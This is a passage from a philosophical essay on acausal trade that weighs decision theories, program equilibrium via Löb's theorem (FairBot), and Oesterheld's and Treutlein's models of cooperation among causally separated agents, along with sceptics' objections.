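This requires *w* to be more than about 0.10. FDT gives the same answer, because the predictor worked out what your decision procedure would return. A causal reasoner takes the $100 however much she loves Freddy, because her choice can't change whether he has already been paid.

Your state of mind at the time of the prediction, before you chose, is a common cause of the choice and the payment. It affects Freddy's bank account through the predictor. An intervention on the choice would leave the payment as it was, so the earlier contact does not make the payment causally dependent on the choice.

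Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of dependence that is both subjunctive and causal, in which a scribe writes down what a calculator displays and would have written something else if the display had been different. Freddy's predictor is more like a second calculator than like the scribe, because it produced its answer before you produced yours.

The earlier contact helps a causal reasoner who follows Spohn and evaluates her whole state of mind instead of a single act. Spohn's approach requires a causal path from that state of mind to the other party. Such a path exists to Freddy, and between colonies that examined each other before parting. But it starts from each party's state of mind at the time of contact. If you became generous only after Freddy had been paid, your generosity had no effect on what he received.

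The defender then has Freddy choose too. Each person's boxes now depend partly on what both of them do, so they also face a prisoner's dilemma. Even someone who cares only about her own money now has a reason to care what Freddy decides. If the predictor filled both sets of boxes before the horizon separated the two people, its predictions connect each person's earlier state of mind to the other's reward, though neither person's later choice affects the other.

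### Probes with different values

In a more elaborate example from 2026, several factions on Earth fail to agree on what to do with their space probes. To avoid both a war and a compromise that nobody likes, they divide up space and give each probe the values of one faction. The probes travel to their regions and turn the matter and energy of stars into enormous computers, which they use at first to work out how best to pursue their faction's values.

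The probes later simulate one another. They may also learn about one another's regions from the old light of galaxies they can see but no longer affect. Many conclude that their values would be better served if they could swap places. Since they can't, each does what another faction would want in its own region if it judges from its simulations that the other probe is likely enough to reciprocate.

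| Step | What connects the probes |
|---|---|
| The factions negotiate and launch the probes | Ordinary causation, including a shared origin |
| Old light arrives from the other regions | Ordinary causation, but only from the past |
| A probe simulates the others | No new contact; the simulation uses what the probe brought with it or has since observed |
| A probe expects the others to do their part if it does its own | Correlation or a shared procedure |
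| Each probe serves another faction's values | No causal effect on the other probe |

The defender who devised the example thinks these probes would be foolish not even to consider trading, but admits that the setup favours trade. Their shared origin explains how the probes could know one another well enough to run good simulations, an advantage that probes in different universes may lack.

Besides being accurate, the simulation must show that the other probe's giving is correlated with the first probe's own, not just that the other will give. A detailed record of the other probe's design may help establish this correlation, but the record will be the same whichever act the first probe chooses.

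The factions could have avoided much of this difficulty by inspecting one another's probes before launch and installing a general rule in all of them, such as to help another faction wherever a probe can achieve a great deal by that faction's values with little sacrifice. The rule would have to be general because the probes learn what their regions contain only after launch, so the factions couldn't have listed every useful trade in advance. The probes would then do much the same things for one another as they would through acausal trade, but because of an agreement made on Earth. Acausal trade is needed only where the factions failed to agree on such a rule or the rule doesn't cover what the probes find.

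### Wills and promises to the dead

One sceptic thinks acausal trade is more like carrying out a will than like trade. Executors distribute a dead woman's property as she wanted. She can't check or respond to what they do, and they can't change anything she did. The law connects the two sides, because it applies to both and is separate from both. The sceptic adds that the woman wrote down her wishes, whereas parties to a pure acausal trade have to infer each other's. Colonies that reached an agreement before parting are closer to the case of the will, because they told each other what they wanted.

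But courts and disappointed heirs can still penalize a dishonest executor. A closer parallel is the case of a father who leaves his daughter a house because she has promised, without anyone else knowing, to look after his orchard. After his death she is in the hitchhiker's position. He has already kept his side of the agreement, and neither CDT nor EDT gives her a reason to tend the orchard if she cares only about the house, though most people would still think she ought to.

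Philosophers disagree about whether she owes this to her father. On one view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises, people who make promises bind themselves by their own powers, not through a social convention or the expectations they create. An obligation of that kind might well survive the loss of contact. *Promises to the Dead* (Taylor, 2021) examines four other explanations of what we owe to the person we promised, based on authority, trust, assurance and reliance, and argues that none of them supports an obligation to keep promises to people who are now dead, although breaking such a promise could wrong the living.

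Part of the worry about the dead is that there is no longer anyone to wrong. *I Owe It To Her* (Franchitti, 2026) discusses George Pitcher's answer that a broken promise wrongs the person who was once alive. This doesn't require backward causation. If the world were destroyed under the president after Ronald Reagan, it would have been true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president, although nothing about him at that time would have been different. Similarly, when the daughter breaks her promise, she makes it true that her father relied on a promise she would break, but she can't cause him to have left the house to someone else.

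Franchitti thinks that close relationships create commitments to another person's interests, and that these commitments can outlast the person. Survivors may honour them without hoping for anything in return from the dead. That explains why someone might keep an agreement after contact has ended, but keeping it without any hope of return is closer to loyalty than to trade.

An obligation to a colony beyond the horizon is easier to make sense of than one to a dead parent, because the colony's people may still exist. But they can't release the first colony from its promise. Suppose a blight means the first colony loses 5 units by giving instead of 1, while the gift is still worth 3 to the second. Before separation, the second colony might have accepted a smaller contribution. After separation, the first colony can't ask, so the settlers should have provided for such changes in the agreement.

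Albrecht (2018) argues in *Graveside and Other Asymmetrical Promises* that a promise can bind someone directly to a person who cannot acknowledge it. If this is right, a colony could bind itself to a partner it had never met. But a partner that never hears of the promise gains no new reason to give anything.

### Whether earlier contact makes the trade coherent

A sense of obligation can change the colonies' problem even for a causal reasoner. Suppose the settlers dislike breaking a binding promise as much as losing *k* units. If the promise binds them unconditionally, they give whenever *k* is greater than 1, whatever the other colony does.

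Now suppose that each promise lapses if the other colony breaks its own. Keeping costs the extra *k* units only if the other colony gives, so with credence *s* that it gives,

U(give) = 3s − 1

U(keep) = 3s − ks

A causal reasoner gives if *ks* is greater than 1. With *k* = 2, the colony gives if it is more than 50 per cent confident that its partner does. It no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma, because it does best by making the same choice as its partner, whether that is to give or to keep, and it can decide without treating its own act as evidence.

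This exchange is also conditional in the way critics require. Each colony gives because it expects the other to give, and that expectation comes from a promise made while they were in contact, as with the record collectors who agree by phone. The critics' argument doesn't rule out such a trade, because the parties could affect each other when they agreed to it, but for the same reason it is not a pure case of acausal trade.

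Even with the agreement, neither colony can respond to what the other does after separation. If the second colony changes its mind once it is out of reach, the first will still give, relying on an intention the second no longer has. Earlier contact therefore makes trade more coherent to the extent that the parties used it to make their later acts depend on each other's promises, policies or sealed stores. For any choice they left open, earlier contact only gives each party better information about how the other is likely to choose.

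## What the parties must know about each other

Colonies that inspected each other before they parted have some idea of how the other chooses, but those that never met have to work this out without any observations. Acausal trade could therefore be coherent and still never happen. The best evidence that it is possible comes from computer programs with complete information about each other.

### Cooperation by mutual proof

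Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each send a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither player would do better by sending a different program. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, calls this arrangement fragile, because the copies would defect if someone added a comment to one or rewrote it in another programming language.

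Critch studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. So it cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects.

The outcome is harder to predict when FairBot meets another FairBot, since each one's move seems to depend on the other's. If each tried to predict the other by running it, each would run a copy of the other running a copy of itself, without end. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them either expected both to defect or gave an invalid argument that they would cooperate.

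Two copies of FairBot do cooperate, because of Löb's theorem, which also leads the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the $5. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and ignore limits on computing time for now.

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Each FairBot will find it and cooperate.
2. So if P is provable, P is true. Anyone can prove this conditional by examining the code.
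3. By Löb's theorem, that is enough to make P provable. Each FairBot finds the proof, and both cooperate.

The theorem used in the third step can be proved with a sentence of arithmetic that refers to its own provability. Let S be the sentence "If S is provable, then P is true."

1. Suppose S is provable. Then one can also prove that S is provable, by checking the proof mechanically.
2. Together, S and "S is provable" imply P, so P is provable too.
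3. We already know that if P is provable, P is true. So P is true.
4. These steps show that if S is provable, then P is true. That is exactly what S states, so we have now proved S.
5. Since S is provable, P is true, and the whole argument is a proof of P.

Real programs cannot search forever. The first versions of FairBot considered proofs of any length, so no physical computer could run them. Critch limits the search to proofs of at most *k* characters and proves a version of Löb's theorem for this case. Write □ₖ for "there is a proof of at most *k* characters that", and p(k) for "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". If one can prove, for every *k*, that

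□ₖ p(k) → p(k)

then one can prove p(k) for every *k* above some threshold. The proof that the programs need has to mention *k*, but it takes few characters to write a number. A million has 20 binary digits, and a trillion has 40. As long as the programs encode proofs efficiently, the length of the required proof grows roughly with the logarithm of *k*, while the limit grows with *k* itself. Once *k* is large enough, the proof fits.

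The programs also don't have to be alike. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, with a search limit that rises with the length of the other's code. Any two fair programs, whatever languages they are written in, cooperate if their search limits are high enough. This is encouraging for acausal trade, since the parties may be very different.

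With the colonies' payoffs, a program that gives to FairBot gets −1 if FairBot doesn't prove in time that the program will give. But as long as the proof system proves only truths, no agent can get the 3 for keeping while FairBot gives, because FairBot gives only when it has proved that its partner will give too.

Critch imagines two FairBots in separate rooms that print their answers at the same moment. Critch argues that it would be logically incoherent for one of them to print "defect" and collect the larger payoff, though a causal reasoner might think it should, because neither printout affects the other. The causal reasoner can reply that a faulty printer could produce this outcome, but a program doesn't choose whether its printer breaks down.

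The two FairBots nearly answer the critics who think that trade requires influence. Each cooperates because the other does, and would defect if the other's code led the other to defect. But the critics can point out that the programs were causally connected earlier, when each read the other's code. Critch notes that a program benefits from its own cooperation through a causal path that comes before it has computed its decision. Even a causal reasoner would choose to send FairBot if the other player were sending it too, because her choice of program affects what the other program reads. So the FairBots resemble colonies that inspected each other before departure. To trade acausally, each program would have to know the other's code without having received it.

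### Where the code would come from

Colonies with a shared past could each take a copy of the other's code with them, but colonies that never met would have to guess. A colony could list every possible program up to a certain length, and its partner's would be somewhere on the list. But there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 binary digits, and a description of a civilisation would presumably need far more digits. Even if the colony worked out what each program would do, it still wouldn't know which one its partner runs.

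Fair programs can cooperate even when they differ greatly, but only if each has an accurate description of the other. If a colony has its partner's code slightly wrong, it proves a theorem about a different program, which may not exist.

The proof does not depend on how the programs got each other's code, so two colonies that each guessed correctly would also cooperate. A critic can answer that a lucky guess is not enough for trade. If the second colony's code had been different, the first colony would have made the same guess and given anyway. Whether it gives depends on the code it guessed, and depends on its partner's conduct only if its guesses are reliable.

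One defender of acausal trade suggests that the parties could trade while knowing much less than each other's complete code. They could start from their common knowledge, meaning what each knows, knows that the other knows, and so on. From this they could build a small computation to serve as an adjudicator, and each would commit in advance to carry out its part of the verdict. The computation could be far simpler than either party, and neither would have to predict the rest of the other's thinking.

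Suppose it is common knowledge between the colonies that each can do a favour from which the other gains three times what the giver loses. The shared computation might be "do the favour if the other gains at least twice what you lose", under which both should give. This requires less than knowing a whole civilisation's code, but the colonies still have to arrive at the same computation. If one of them settles on "at least four times what you lose", it should keep under that rule.

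The first colony also needs a reason to follow the verdict. The computation returns "give" whether or not the colony follows it, so the colonies' decisions to follow it must be correlated, not just the verdicts they receive.

People usually get common knowledge from conversations and public events. Parties that were never in contact have neither, so their common knowledge is limited to mathematics, perhaps the laws of physics, and whatever conclusions any careful reasoner would reach in their position.

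### Cooperation with a crowd

A party may not need to identify a particular partner. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, starts from a version of Hofstadter's letters in which each of twenty similar people can add either $2 to everyone else's payoff or $5 to their own. Oesterheld argues that if the universe is large enough, we are already playing a game like this with strangers. Some of them would reason as we do about such problems but have different goals, and could advance our goals a great deal while giving up little of their own.

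In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent cares only about reducing suffering but lives where very little suffering remains. It can either reduce suffering by one more unit or do 100 units of good by the values of agents who care about things like art and science. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art lives in a world that already has plenty of it, but also has suffering that the agent could easily relieve. If the two agents think alike, each one's decision to help the other is evidence that the other will help too.

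Oesterheld accepts that most distant agents' choices may be uncorrelated with ours, but thinks the large number of agents can make up for this. If each of a billion agents is one percentage point more likely to cooperate given that we do, we can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

But those 10 million agents are useful to us only if enough of them serve our values. Suppose that each set of values has *K* holders, all out of one another's reach, and that each holder can give at the colonies' rates to one other set of values picked at random. If one holder gives, let δ be the amount by which this raises the probability that any other agent gives. By her own values, she loses 1 from her gift and expects to lose δ(K − 1) from gifts by others who share her values. She expects to gain 3δK from agents with different values. An evidential reasoner therefore gives if

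3δK > 1 + δ(K − 1), or equivalently δ > 1/(2K + 1)

δ has to exceed 1/3 when each set of values has a single holder, as with the two colonies, but only about 0.0005 when each set has 1,000 holders. So weak correlations are enough in a crowd if many of its members want the same things. If everyone wants something different, the correlations have to be as strong as with one partner.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) raises a similar concern about a more general model, in which each of *n* players is a civilisation in its own universe. Each player has a type, which covers its values and what it can do for its own and other types' values. Types are assigned at random, with probabilities that everyone knows. Each player learns only its own type and revises its beliefs about the others accordingly.

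The value of an outcome to a player is the sum of what all the players do for its values. (This leaves out anyone who cares about average happiness across all universes, since an average is not a sum of separate contributions.) For a player of type *t*, the expected value is

EU_t = u_{t,t} + (n − 1) × Σ_{t′} P(t′ | t) × u_{t′,t}

Here u_{t′,t} is how much a player of type *t′* does for the values of type *t*, and P(t′ | t) is the probability, for a player of type *t*, that any other given player is of type *t′*.

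If players treat one another's acts as independent, each simply serves its own values. Treutlein therefore uses a concept from Spohn called a dependency equilibrium. This is a set of beliefs about everyone's acts, possibly correlated, on which every act that a player might perform is best by the evidential calculation. Cooperation by everyone qualifies if each type expects to do at least as well as it would if everyone served their own values. Writing Δu for the difference that cooperating makes to each contribution, the condition is

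Δu_{t,t} + (n − 1) × Σ_{t′} P(t′ | t) × Δu_{t′,t} ≥ 0

Suppose there are two types with the colonies' payoffs, and let *x* be the probability that another player has the other type's values. A player loses 1 by giving, gains 3 when a player of the other type gives, and loses 1 when a player of its own type gives. The condition becomes

(n − 1)(4x − 1) ≥ 1

With two players, *x* must be at least 1/2, and with very many players it only has to be slightly above 1/4. A player who is more than 75 per cent sure that any given stranger shares its values has nothing to gain, even if everyone's choices match perfectly.

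In one of Treutlein's examples, the number of players can determine whether cooperating is better. Each player is equally likely to be one of two types, and players of the same type always act alike. A player can cooperate, producing 2 units for each type's values, or serve itself, producing 3 for its own type's values and none for the other's. With only one other player, serving oneself is better, because it is worth at least 4.5 and cooperating is worth at most 4. With ten others, cooperating is worth 22 and serving oneself 18 if the two types' choices match perfectly. If they don't, cooperating with ten others is better only when the other type's probability of cooperating is more than 60 percentage points higher if one's own type cooperates than if it doesn't.

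These results show that beliefs favouring cooperation can be consistent, but not that anyone has reason to hold them. An outcome in which everyone serves their own values is also always a dependency equilibrium, and it is the only kind possible if the players' acts are independent. Treutlein assumes that all players share the same beliefs about how everyone will act, and concedes that this is too restrictive unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation makes their beliefs agree. Separated parties cannot interact, so they would have to rely on simulation or on reasoning in similar ways.

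### Doubts about values and terms

Treutlein also calculates how quickly the gains shrink when players doubt that others have different values. Two types of players divide their resources between the two sets of values. The value produced rises with the square root of the resources spent in one version, and with their logarithm in the other, where each player has a billion units to spend. The table gives the gain from cooperation, compared with everyone serving their own values, calculated from Treutlein's formulas.

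| Probability that another player has the other values | Gain with square roots | Gain with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 9% |

In the square-root version, the gains fall roughly with the square of the probability that a useful partner exists. A lower probability reduces both the chance of having a partner and the amount that partner contributes, since it has similar doubts. Armstrong had earlier called this a double decrease. In the logarithmic version, the gains fall more slowly because the first resources spent on neglected values do so much good that even a little cooperation remains worthwhile.

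The parties must also expect the same terms. Oesterheld imagines that you and two other people can send each other cake but cannot communicate. You have one vanilla and one strawberry cake and like vanilla twice as much. The second person has three vanilla cakes but likes strawberry four times as much. The third has one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally. All three would be better off if you ended up with two vanilla cakes and one strawberry, the second person with one strawberry, and the third with two vanilla. But infinitely many other divisions would also benefit everyone, so even if all three are sure that they think alike, it is unclear what you can infer from sending a cake about what the others will send.

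Treutlein proves that an outcome is efficient only if all the cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values, so they have to agree on the weights. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which in its simplest form maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. It follows from a few plausible principles, so separated parties might each find it obvious, as Schelling's subjects did Grand Central Station when asked where to meet someone in New York. However, the solution depends on what would happen without a deal, and Treutlein leaves open how separated parties should settle that. Some parties can also be better off cooperating only among themselves than accepting this solution.

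### A partner who may not exist

The first colony can be wrong about its partner's values or terms, and it can also be wrong that there is a partner at all. Let *e* now be the probability that the partner exists, and suppose that the colony's own act is no evidence about this. The evidential values become

V(give) = 3ep − 1

V(keep) = 3eq

so the colony gives only if

e(p − q) > 1/3

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.2 as before, and *e* = 0.4, the product is 0.28. The colony keeps, because giving is worth 0.08 and keeping is worth 0.24. For giving to be worthwhile, the colony would need to be at least 48 per cent confident that its partner exists. Even a perfect correlation would not justify giving to a partner whose probability of existing was below 1/3.

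Now suppose there may also be a third colony that detests the songs the second colony loves. It too has a forest, and it is more likely to preserve the trees if the first colony keeps its singers silent. It gives with probability 0.9 if the first colony keeps, and 0.2 if the first colony gives. If this rival exists with probability *f*, then

V(give) = 3(ep + fq) − 1

V(keep) = 3(eq + fp)

When *e* and *f* are equal, the terms in brackets are the same, and giving is worse by exactly the 1 unit it costs. With both at 0.4, giving is worth 0.32 and keeping 1.32. In general, the colony gives only if

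(e − f)(p − q) > 1/3

The colony must therefore have reason to think both that the partner probably exists and that a rival is less likely. If the partner exists with probability 0.6 and the rival with probability 0.1, the left side is 0.35, and giving is barely worthwhile.

Sceptics compare this with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, but he considered only one god. Other possible gods might reward different beliefs or punish belief in Pascal's God. Nesov's counterfactual mugging has the same problem, because there could also be a predictor, No-mega, that rewards people who refuse to pay.

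Larger rewards don't solve the problem, because a rival could offer just as much and the two offers would still cancel. Without a rival, if the partner's gift were worth *G* times what the first colony gives up, the threshold for giving would be e(p − q) > 1/*G*. If *G* were a trillion, the colony could have reason to give to a partner whose probability of existing was barely more than one in a trillion. This resembles Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands money by promising a reward so vast that it outweighs any doubt about the promise.

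Oesterheld argues that cooperation with a crowd is usually different because the gain is probable, unlike the mugger's reward. If a box holds a million balls, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, close to 1,000 of them will almost certainly be blue. Likewise, if there are enough distant agents, some will almost certainly cooperate, however unlikely any particular one is to do so.

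That answer works for doubts that are independent from one agent to the next. But doubts about whether the universe is large enough, or whether distant choices are correlated with ours at all, apply to every agent at once, so adding more agents doesn't reduce them. Oesterheld makes an exception for people who are sceptical of the underlying assumptions. If those assumptions had a 10 per cent chance of being true, cooperation would be an ordinary gamble, but a one-in-a-billion chance would make it much more like the mugging.

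### Too many possible partners

The sceptics' broader complaint is that we have no description of any partner. Without contact, neither party knows which of the countless possible parties to model, though stories about acausal trade usually involve two parties who model each other in detail. One sceptic argues that as agents become more complex, the number of possible sets of values grows much faster than the agents' ability to reason about them. Another suggests that, among all the programs in some simple programming language, those that give to imaginary partners might vastly outnumber those whose partners are real.

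The historian who puts out an apple for an ancient civilisation's descendants at least knows that the civilisation existed. A sceptic argues that, without such evidence, perhaps one civilisation in 10¹⁰⁰ would care about apples in that spot, and half of those might want no apple there. The sceptic concludes that it wouldn't be worth even a moment's thought to find out whether more of them want an apple there than don't.

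Defenders can answer that the historian should not look for such a specific wish. Oesterheld argues that we need to know only that we are benefiting many cooperators, not which species they belong to. We could study how evolution and culture shape values and make educated guesses about which values are common. A wish for apples in one spot is probably about as likely as the opposite wish, but there may be many more agents who want less suffering than agents who want more. If so, *e* is larger than *f* for broad values, though they are about equal for apples.

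How well this works depends on how values are distributed. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so a future that left out one of them, such as our dislike of boredom, could lose nearly everything we care about. If agents' values form small clusters with empty space between them, acting on a slightly wrong idea of another agent's values helps nobody, whereas if values cover a continuous region, it helps some other agent instead. Oesterheld thinks that a large multiverse would fill many of the gaps between the clusters we see on Earth, since religions and political movements could easily have combined their ideas differently. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it comes only from Earth.

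Even if we knew an agent's values, we might have nothing to offer. Oesterheld imagines a species that cares only about its own members, who could not exist under our laws of physics. He also describes mathematicians who want new theorems but are so good at finding them that we could add none. A ruler who wants only paperclips also gains nothing by trading with one who wants only staples if a ton of steel makes as much of either, because making some of the other's product would reduce a ruler's own output by the same amount.

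Another reply is that separated parties should look for norms that nearly all of them could accept, instead of bargaining with one partner at a time. Its proponent suggests respect for boundaries as one such norm, such as not entering a home or visiting a planet without consent. Skins, fences and borders are easy to recognise, so many civilisations might arrive at the same norm, and moral philosophers may already be doing much of the necessary reasoning.

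Payor's lemma, a simpler relative of Löb's theorem, shows that adopting a norm because others would adopt it for the same reason need not involve endless reasoning, though it sounds circular. Let *x* be "everyone adopts the norm", and suppose that everyone will adopt it if they can prove "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". If this supposition is itself provable, then by the lemma *x* is provable too.

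1. If *x* is true, then "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true" holds trivially.
2. So a proof of *x* would yield a proof of that conditional, and everyone would then adopt the norm.
3. This means that if *x* is provable, *x* is true. We have now proved the conditional, so everyone adopts the norm.

The lemma requires all the parties to use this rule and to know that they all do, so a civilisation can't use the lemma to find out whether anyone else is using the rule. One commenter questioned why separated civilisations would settle on norms when they could merge their values into a single goal and pursue that. A norm about boundaries gives the first colony a reason to treat its neighbours well only if distant parties care how it treats those neighbours and are more likely to reciprocate if it treats them well.

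A 2026 proposal emphasises how large the gains could be. Some universes may be far better than others at producing particular things, so each could specialise in what it produces best for everyone who cooperates. If a universe could do 1,000 units of good by others' values for every unit it gave up, and the others could do the same for it, *e*(*p* − *q*) would have to exceed only 0.001. The proposal involves simulating other universes to learn what their inhabitants value, but someone must still decide which universes to simulate and how probable each is. It also assumes that values differ, since there is little to trade if most minds end up wanting the same things.

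The sceptics may be right that no separated party will ever have good enough evidence to make giving worthwhile. Acausal trade would then be unwise, but it would still be coherent. Some trades might even happen, if two overconfident colonies both gave and their choices really were connected in the way they believed.

Better evidence could change the sceptics' minds. If the first colony found a reliable record of the second's code in its archives, the sceptics would have to recalculate *e*, *p* and *q*, and might conclude that the first colony should give. A critic who thinks trade requires causal influence would have no reason to change her mind, because the record would not let either colony affect what the other does now.
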